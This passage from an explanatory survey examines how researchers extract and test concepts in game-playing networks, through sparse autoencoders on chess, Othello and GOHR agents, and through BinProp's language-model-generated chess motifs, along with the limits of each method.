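Schut and colleagues describe this concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. They admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They built a graph linking AlphaZero's concepts to ones people had already labelled, including Stockfish's scores, and found that this one was positively linked to White's space. The labelled concepts thus helped describe a concept that the researchers had found without them. They also suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it considers relevant to a position. If so, many of the new concepts are unusual combinations of old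 ones.

### Sparse autoencoders in chess

A sparse autoencoder can extract thousands of features at once. It converts a list of activations $h$ into a longer list of features $f$, then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and constants $b$ to minimise

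$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty of strength $\lambda$ that leaves only a few features active at a time. Ideally, each feature then stands for one idea. NMF uses a small set of factors and no such penalty.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) combines this method with Schut's comparison of good and bad lines, using Leela Chess Zero. The autoencoder has one group of features for what a preferred line and a worse line share, and another for what distinguishes them. Poupart found features that seemed to represent piece protection and rook threats, but picked these examples by hand.

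The checks on the whole set were much less encouraging. A linear classifier used the features to predict whether a position came from a preferred line or a worse one. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.566 with the distinguishing features and 0.537 with the shared ones. If the two kinds of line were equally common, guessing would score about 0.5. The text reports that the shared features did better, which contradicts the published scores. Many shared features had memorised particular lines.

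Two years later, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) analyzed a much stronger version of Leela, which plays at grandmaster level without search. They replaced each part of its layers with a sparse approximation and trained the approximations on 800 million squares, the equivalent of 12.5 million positions. To interpret a feature, they looked at the squares where it was most active, guessed what it meant, and wrote a rule to check the guess. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule where the feature is active.

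| Meaning given to the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square where the network's preferred move ends | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Position the network values above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Queen exchange | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Checkmate threat by the opponent's queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Writing the rule after finding the feature has an advantage over probing from a list, because the feature can suggest a rule that nobody would have thought to test. The rules can also show where a feature's name is wrong. Lin and colleagues explain low recall by feature splitting, in which several features divide one idea between them. That may be right, but a feature active for only a tenth of queen mate threats represents something narrower than "queen mate threat", and the name doesn't show what that is. Five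 of the six tactical features had precisions between 64.5% and 83.5%, lower than most of the other features, although Lin and colleagues describe precision as consistently high, particularly for rare tactical patterns. Even 67% can be impressive for a very rare pattern.

Three chess players, rated from over 1000 to over 2100, also scored how consistent each feature was on a scale of 1 to 5. Features from the part of the network that processes each square separately averaged 4.15, compared with 2.05 for individual neurons, so the features are much easier to interpret. However, the scores depend on whether people can see a pattern, so a feature that represents an idea they don't have would score low.

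Besides naming features, Lin and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured how the probability of a move changed. They studied a position where White can give checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, against 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7. Its features represented the support of White's bishop on d3, which the checkmate needs, and the defence by Black's rook on f7. As a possible mechanism for the mistake, the researchers propose that some features gave too much weight to defensive considerations involving the pawn on g2. This explanation is more specific than a general king safety score could provide, but it concerns one position that the researchers selected.

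### Checking against known answers

In chess, nobody has a complete list of the features an autoencoder should find. Othello is a better test because probes had already shown that Othello-GPT represents the state of every square, as long as the labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty". There are 64 squares with three possible states each, which makes 192 features to look for.

In an early test on a newly trained Othello network, a sparse autoencoder found far fewer square states than linear probes did. The probes could detect 180 of the 192 states with an AUC above 0.9, and the other 12 belonged to the four central squares, which are never empty. Only 9 of the autoencoder's 1,024 features detected a square state that accurately. All nine detected empty squares, the easiest case because the network only has to check whether anyone has played there. Using earlier layers and a slightly different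 design raised the total to 33. The network was weaker than the original Othello-GPT, with illegal moves making up about 5% of its predictions instead of 0.01%, but another group found very similar results on the original.

The autoencoder did what its training rewarded, reproducing about 83% of the variance in the activations. The likely problem is that the penalty on active features favours combinations. If discs on c3 and d3 often belong to the same player, using one feature for both incurs a smaller penalty than using two. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild a network's activations fairly well and still miss the concepts people would use to describe them.

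The result also depends on what counts as finding a concept. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* questions the assumption that each square state should have its own feature, and asks whether all the features together are enough to reconstruct the board. A feature for "my disc on c3 and my disc on d3" fails the first test because it misses every position with only one of the discs, but it helps with the second because its activity shows what is on both squares. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning* (2024) extends this work to language models trained on written chess and Othello games, and introduces two board-based measures of autoencoder quality. Both tests use a list that people wrote in advance. That list is complete for the board state, but no similar list exists for strategy.

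The design of the autoencoder matters too. Cao and colleagues used the distance between successive activations to detect illegal moves in Othello-GPT, then repeated the test on the features from eight kinds of autoencoder. Only some improved on the AUC of 0.68 from the raw activations, and the best reached about 0.75.

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, chose a game simple enough that they knew which concepts the agent needed. In the Game of Hidden Rules, an agent puts shapes into four buckets and learns only whether the game accepts each move. Each game uses one of two rules, and no shape goes in the same bucket under both. For example, circles go in bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other. The agent can't know which rule applies before its first move, so its best strategy is to guess a rule and switch if the game rejects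 the move. The trained agent did this in the games the researchers examined.

They then checked whether an autoencoder's features matched eight concepts (the four shapes and the four buckets). For each concept, they took all the features with at least 80% precision and measured how often at least one of them was active when the concept was present.

| Concepts | At least one feature active when the concept is present | Concept present when at least one feature is active |
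|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Buckets | 100% | 51.3% |

The figure can be as low as 51.3% even when every feature is at least 80% precise, because the features' false alarms add up while their correct detections overlap. Suppose four features are each active on 100 decisions, and the concept is present in the same 80 for all of them, but each has its own 20 false alarms. Together they are active on 160 decisions, and the concept is present in only half of them. A large group of features can therefore cover every case more easily, but this is weaker evidence that any one of them stands for the concept. The result for buckets is also less surprising because Tan and colleagues trained the autoencoder to reproduce the agent's move scores as well as its activations, and the choice of bucket is part of the move.

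One feature was active mostly at the start of a game, when the agent put a circle in bucket 1, and these moves succeeded about half the time. It seems to represent trying out one of the rules, which is a strategy and not just a visible property of the board. But Tan and colleagues could recognise it easily because they already knew both rules.

### What people still choose

All of these methods require someone to choose which activations to examine. Cao and colleagues used layer 5 of Othello-GPT, and Schut and colleagues used two of AlphaZero's late layers. A concept in one layer may not be the same concept in another. Schut (2025) tested this on an image classifier in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* by carrying the vector for "striped" from one layer to a later one, and found that the vectors were inconsistent. Studying every layer, as Lin and colleagues did, avoids this choice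 but produces far more features than people can check.

These methods assume that a network represents a concept linearly, as a direction in its activations, so that adding more of the direction means more of the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may cause them to miss concepts that a network represents in other ways. Researchers solved this problem for disc colour in Othello by changing the labels, but a search without labels doesn't show that a change is needed.

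Comparing good and bad lines can reveal only what differs between them. If AlphaZero keeps its king equally safe in the line it prefers and in all those it rejects, king safety will not appear, even if that is the reason the search never seriously considered any other line. The results also depend on which bad lines are chosen. Poupart acknowledges that the sampling choices may have biased the results, and that it is unclear how many moves the good and bad lines should be allowed to share.

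A method that produces thousands of candidate concepts needs a way to discard most of them. Schut's filters favour concepts that AlphaZero learned late, that a weaker network can learn from examples, and that fit AlphaZero's games better than human games. They would probably discard a concept that AlphaZero learned early but people never discovered, because the weaker versions would already have learned it. By contrast, people who select features by how understandable they look tend to favour ideas they already have.

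Researchers usually name a feature after the examples in which it is strongest, but these can share several properties. In Schut's experiments with artificial images, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" became harder to separate when the two appeared together more often, and a class defined only by striped triangles seemed to depend on red. In chess, a feature for an exposed king could easily be named "queen attack" if most of its strongest examples had a queen nearby. Checking the name requires a concept function, positions where the queen and the exposed king occur separately, and an intervention to see which of them affects the move.

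## Having language models propose the concepts

Sparse autoencoders find features that people have to name. A language model can instead write named concepts along with the code that computes them, and a program can then test each one. Press and Golubev built a method of this kind, BinProp (short for "binary properties"), in October 2026. They call their yes-or-no concepts motifs. BinProp aims to explain in words why an engine such as Stockfish prefers one move to another.

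### How BinProp builds its list

BinProp uses 200,000 positions from strong players' online games, with scores from Stockfish 18. In half of them the side to move is ahead by 1.25 to 2.5 pawns (the winning set), and in the other half it is behind by the same margin (the losing set). A language model then goes through a loop 100 times:

1. The model sees its recent proposals and their results, the current list of motifs and a few sample positions. It writes a Python function that returns True or False for any position, plus a name and a one-sentence description.
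2. A program runs the function $f$ on both sets and computes the gap

$$\Delta(f) = P(f \text{ true} \mid \text{winning}) - P(f \text{ true} \mid \text{losing})$$

3. BinProp rejects the motif if the gap is not more than one percentage point.
4. BinProp measures overlap. It takes the winning positions where the new motif is true and finds the share in which an existing motif is also true. If the share is above 70%, BinProp rejects the new motif, unless its gap is larger than that of every motif it overlaps. In that case it replaces them.
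5. After a rejection, the model receives the reason, often with positions that illustrate the problem.

"The side to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of winning positions and 5.5% of losing ones, a gap of 56 points. A language model later proposed a narrower motif about favourable exchanges, such as having an extra knight or bishop for one or two pawns. BinProp rejected it because the side to move was also ahead in material in all 10,870 winning positions where the motif was true, and the motif's gap was only 9.7 points.

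The final list depends partly on the order of the proposals, because the overlap test works in only one direction. Material advantage was true in 61,523 winning positions, and the narrower motif covered 17.7% of these. If the model had proposed the narrower motif first, BinProp would have kept both.

To explain a move, BinProp picks up to three motifs from the list. It favours motifs that have a large gap and are true in positions after the better move but false in positions after the worse one. Another program then turns the result into sentences with help from a language model.

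### Testing an explanation

An explanation can fit the positions it came from by chance. Press and Golubev test for this with 100 starting positions from master games. In each, the best move keeps an advantage of about one pawn, and an alternative loses it. Stockfish plays out several continuations after each move, stopping at quiet positions where no capture or check is pending.

Suppose Black has a pawn on d6 in every continuation after the better move and in none after the worse one. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" then separates the two groups perfectly but doesn't explain the advantage. To detect such motifs, Press and Golubev add nearby negatives. They follow a good continuation almost to its end, have the player with the advantage choose a weaker move, and keep the position after the reply if the advantage is gone. The pawn is usually still on d6 in that position, so the motif is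 true where it should be false.

The language model receives four good positions and four bad ones, but no nearby negatives. The test uses eight new good positions, eight new bad ones and eight nearby negatives. A motif's generalization score is its lowest accuracy across these three groups. For example, a motif that is right on 7 of the 8 good positions, 6 of the 8 bad ones and 1 of the 8 nearby negatives scores 0.125.

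Press and Golubev compared BinProp with direct prompting, in which the same model proposes three motifs for each position from scratch.

| Model | Direct prompting | BinProp | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.102 | 0.174 | 0.072 (0.040 to 0.103) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 | 0.144 (0.105 to 0.184) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 | 0.214 | 0.042 (−0.004 to 0.088) |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.079 | 0.216 | 0.136 (0.089 to 0.186) |
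| GLM-5.2 | 0.051 | 0.233 | 0.182 (0.147 to 0.218) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 | 0.169 (0.132 to 0.206) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 | 0.242 (0.210 to 0.275) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 | 0.265 (0.220 to 0.311) |

Direct prompting performed poorly because the models relied on details of the board. One motif from Fable 5 checked only that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. BinProp helped every model, though DeepSeek's gain could be due to chance.

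A function that tossed a coin for each position would score about 0.35, more than any model in the table, because its worst group would average about 2.8 correct out of 8. Real motifs score lower because positions that share most of their moves also share most of their features, so a motif often gets a whole group wrong and scores zero. The score is useful for comparing methods that both propose real chess properties, but 0.296 doesn't mean that the motifs explain 30% of anything.

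It is also unclear how much the feedback in the loop helps. In short runs, one per model, Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 did better when they proposed motifs without feedback. In a second test, with three runs per model, three of the four models did better with feedback than with independent proposals. Checking motifs against the eight example positions mattered far more. When motifs were ranked by the gap alone, without this check, Qwen's score fell from 17.8% to 1.6%.

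### Do the scores mean anything to players?

Fifteen titled players, from national masters to international masters, compared pairs of explanations without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, but this is weak evidence because the 95% interval, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes 50%. On questions where the players all agreed, the preference rose to 74.6%, but the interval still included 50% (48.4% to 94.7%). Two players judging the same question agreed only 63% of the time. The study also didn't measure whether the explanations helped anyone play better, which the grandmaster study with AlphaZero's concepts tried to do.

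Press and Golubev also tested whether higher-scoring motifs help evaluate positions. They drew many sets of ten motifs from the four best runs and fitted a weighted sum of each set to Stockfish's scores. They checked how often the sum ranked a continuation after Stockfish's best move above one after a worse move. Sets with higher generalization scores agreed with Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66. The generalization score also relies on Stockfish to classify positions as good or bad, so some of this correlation comes from using Stockfish in both measures.

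The same method worked in three other games, using a different engine to label the positions in each.

| Game | Direct prompting, range over eight models | BinProp, range | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.051 to 0.245 | 0.149 to 0.314 | 8 |
| Draughts | 0.130 to 0.425 | 0.241 to 0.528 | 7 |
| Shogi | 0.086 to 0.300 | 0.233 to 0.336 | 8 |

The exception was Fable 5 in draughts, which fell from 0.355 to 0.241. The Go results are the most useful for choosing concepts, because Go had no hand-written evaluation to take them from. The models wrote working code for concepts such as territory, estimated from the density of nearby stones, and the number of stones in groups close to capture.

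### What the models proposed

The eight models produced 192 chess motifs, from 11 by Kimi-K3 to 44 by GPT-5.5. This is nearly as many as the 209 concepts tested in AlphaZero, and people didn't have to write any of the 192. Most of the models' sets include material advantage and the bishop pair.

Some motifs cover concepts missing from the older lists. Opus 5 wrote one for initiative, which the AlphaZero list lacks, called "Opponent starved of forcing resources". It compares how many safe checks, winning captures and similar threats each side has, and its gap is 10.1 points. Another Opus 5 motif is true when a much larger share of the opponent's legal moves would put the moved piece at risk. Both ideas are hard to program by hand, though any strong player would recognise them.

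A concept can have a positive gap without being a good explanation. For example, DeepSeek's list includes having a bishop on the same colour of square as one's own central pawns. Players normally call this a bad bishop and consider it a weakness, and Opus 5 has a motif in which it is a problem for the opponent. DeepSeek's version probably passed because the side that is ahead tends to have more bishops and pawns, so it is more likely to have almost any arrangement of them.

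The strongest runs also tend to combine several ideas in one motif. Fable 5 did this in 19 of its 20 motifs. One of these motifs can be true because of a profitable capture, a weak enemy pawn, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king. Such a motif may generalize better because it covers more cases, but telling a player that it is true explains less.

BinProp's rules exclude some concepts even if the model proposes them. A motif takes a single position as input, so it can't record that a player gave up a pawn three moves ago. It also has to favour one side. "The centre is locked" would probably be about equally common in winning and losing positions, so BinProp would reject it even if an agent's plans depended on it.

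The larger limitation is that the models learned chess from people's writing, so they have no obvious way to propose the machine-only knowledge that Schut and colleagues looked for in AlphaZero. At best, they might combine familiar ideas in unusual ways. For example, one rule from GPT-5.5 requires both queens, no bishops, at least two friendly knights and advanced pawns near the enemy king. This combination may be a real insight or just a quirk of the 200,000 positions.

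The labels also limit what BinProp can find. In Go, the labels come from KataGo, which misjudges large loops of stones, so a motif that correctly described the danger to a loop would look wrong.

### Evidence from chess commentary

Chess commentary gives a more direct estimate of what language models leave out. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) splits expert comments on 125 positions into short statements and counts how many of these ideas appear in a model's commentary. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro with chess tools, covered 60.9%. Tools can make commentary more accurate without supplying the missing ideas. They reduced GPT-5.4's rate of false claims from 22.0% to 9.2%, but its coverage barely changed, from 44.6% to 44.0%. Claude Opus 4.7's coverage did rise with tools, from 45.3% to 58.3%.

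These figures probably understate the models' knowledge. Each position had only one expert source, so a model got no credit for a different but sound idea, and the automatic judge was stricter than the human annotators. The models also had to explain one move, whereas BinProp's models could propose ideas 100 times.

Naming the right concept may not be enough, either, because a word like "fork" doesn't specify which piece should move where. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, gave language models chess puzzles with different kinds of help and had Stockfish score the final positions from 0 to 1. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.622 with no help, 0.611 with the puzzle's concept keywords and 0.851 with a small tree of the engine's moves. The keywords raised a weaker model's score from 0.195 to 0.320, but the engine's moves raised it to 0.602.

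Language models are also an imperfect substitute for people in testing explanations. When Cui and colleagues tested players against several replies by the opponent, 30 students did slightly better with plans written by a human author, while o3 did better with plans written by a language model. The differences were small, and when the opponent played only the engine's main reply, the students did better with the language model's plans.

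### Connecting a motif to a network

Press and Golubev state that their score does not measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. BinProp describes how positions after a good move differ from positions after a worse one. It does not use an engine's activations, and the engine may have preferred the move for other reasons.

An earlier method does start from a network. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024), Kim, Goh and colleagues took 21 concepts from Stockfish 8 and trained linear classifiers to detect them in the last layer of Leela Chess Zero before its outputs. To explain a move, they found the concepts whose scores it changed most and gave them to a language model to write the comment. In ratings by five strong players, the comments scored 0.60 for correctness, compared with 0.43 when the language model had only the engine's evaluation.

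The classifiers averaged 91% accuracy, but this was measured only on the 5% of positions with the highest values of each concept and the 5% with the lowest, which makes the task easier. A change in a concept's score also doesn't show that the concept caused the network to choose the move. In Press and Golubev's test, these comments scored 0.051 after a model translated them into code, compared with 0.031 for direct prompting.

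Kim and colleagues left out forks, pins and open files because they had too few labels. BinProp's motifs avoid this problem because each is a concept function that can label any number of positions. A researcher could take one, such as Opus 5's motif for enemy pieces tied to passive defence, and train probes for it at every layer of Leela's network.

Many motifs are true only if the side to move is not behind in material, so a probe could score well just by detecting material. The probe would need to be trained and tested only on positions that meet this condition, which would remove much of the problem. Rare motifs would also need many more positions. One motif about king safety at level material was true in only about 5,700 of the 200,000 positions, so finding 50,000 where it is true would take about 1.75 million.

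If the probe succeeded, the next step would be to change the activations along its direction and see whether the network's moves changed as expected for that motif. Retraining a network without the motif's positions would then measure how much playing strength depends on those positions. Doing this for all 192 motifs, with the 9,000 games per concept that Pálsson and Björnsson used for Stockfish, would take 192 new networks and about 1.7 million games.

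Retraining also works better for narrow motifs than for broad ones. Opus 5's "Positional dominance without material deficit" has a gap of 34.8 points, so it is true in at least 34.8% of the winning positions. Removing all of those positions could weaken the network simply because it would have less training data.
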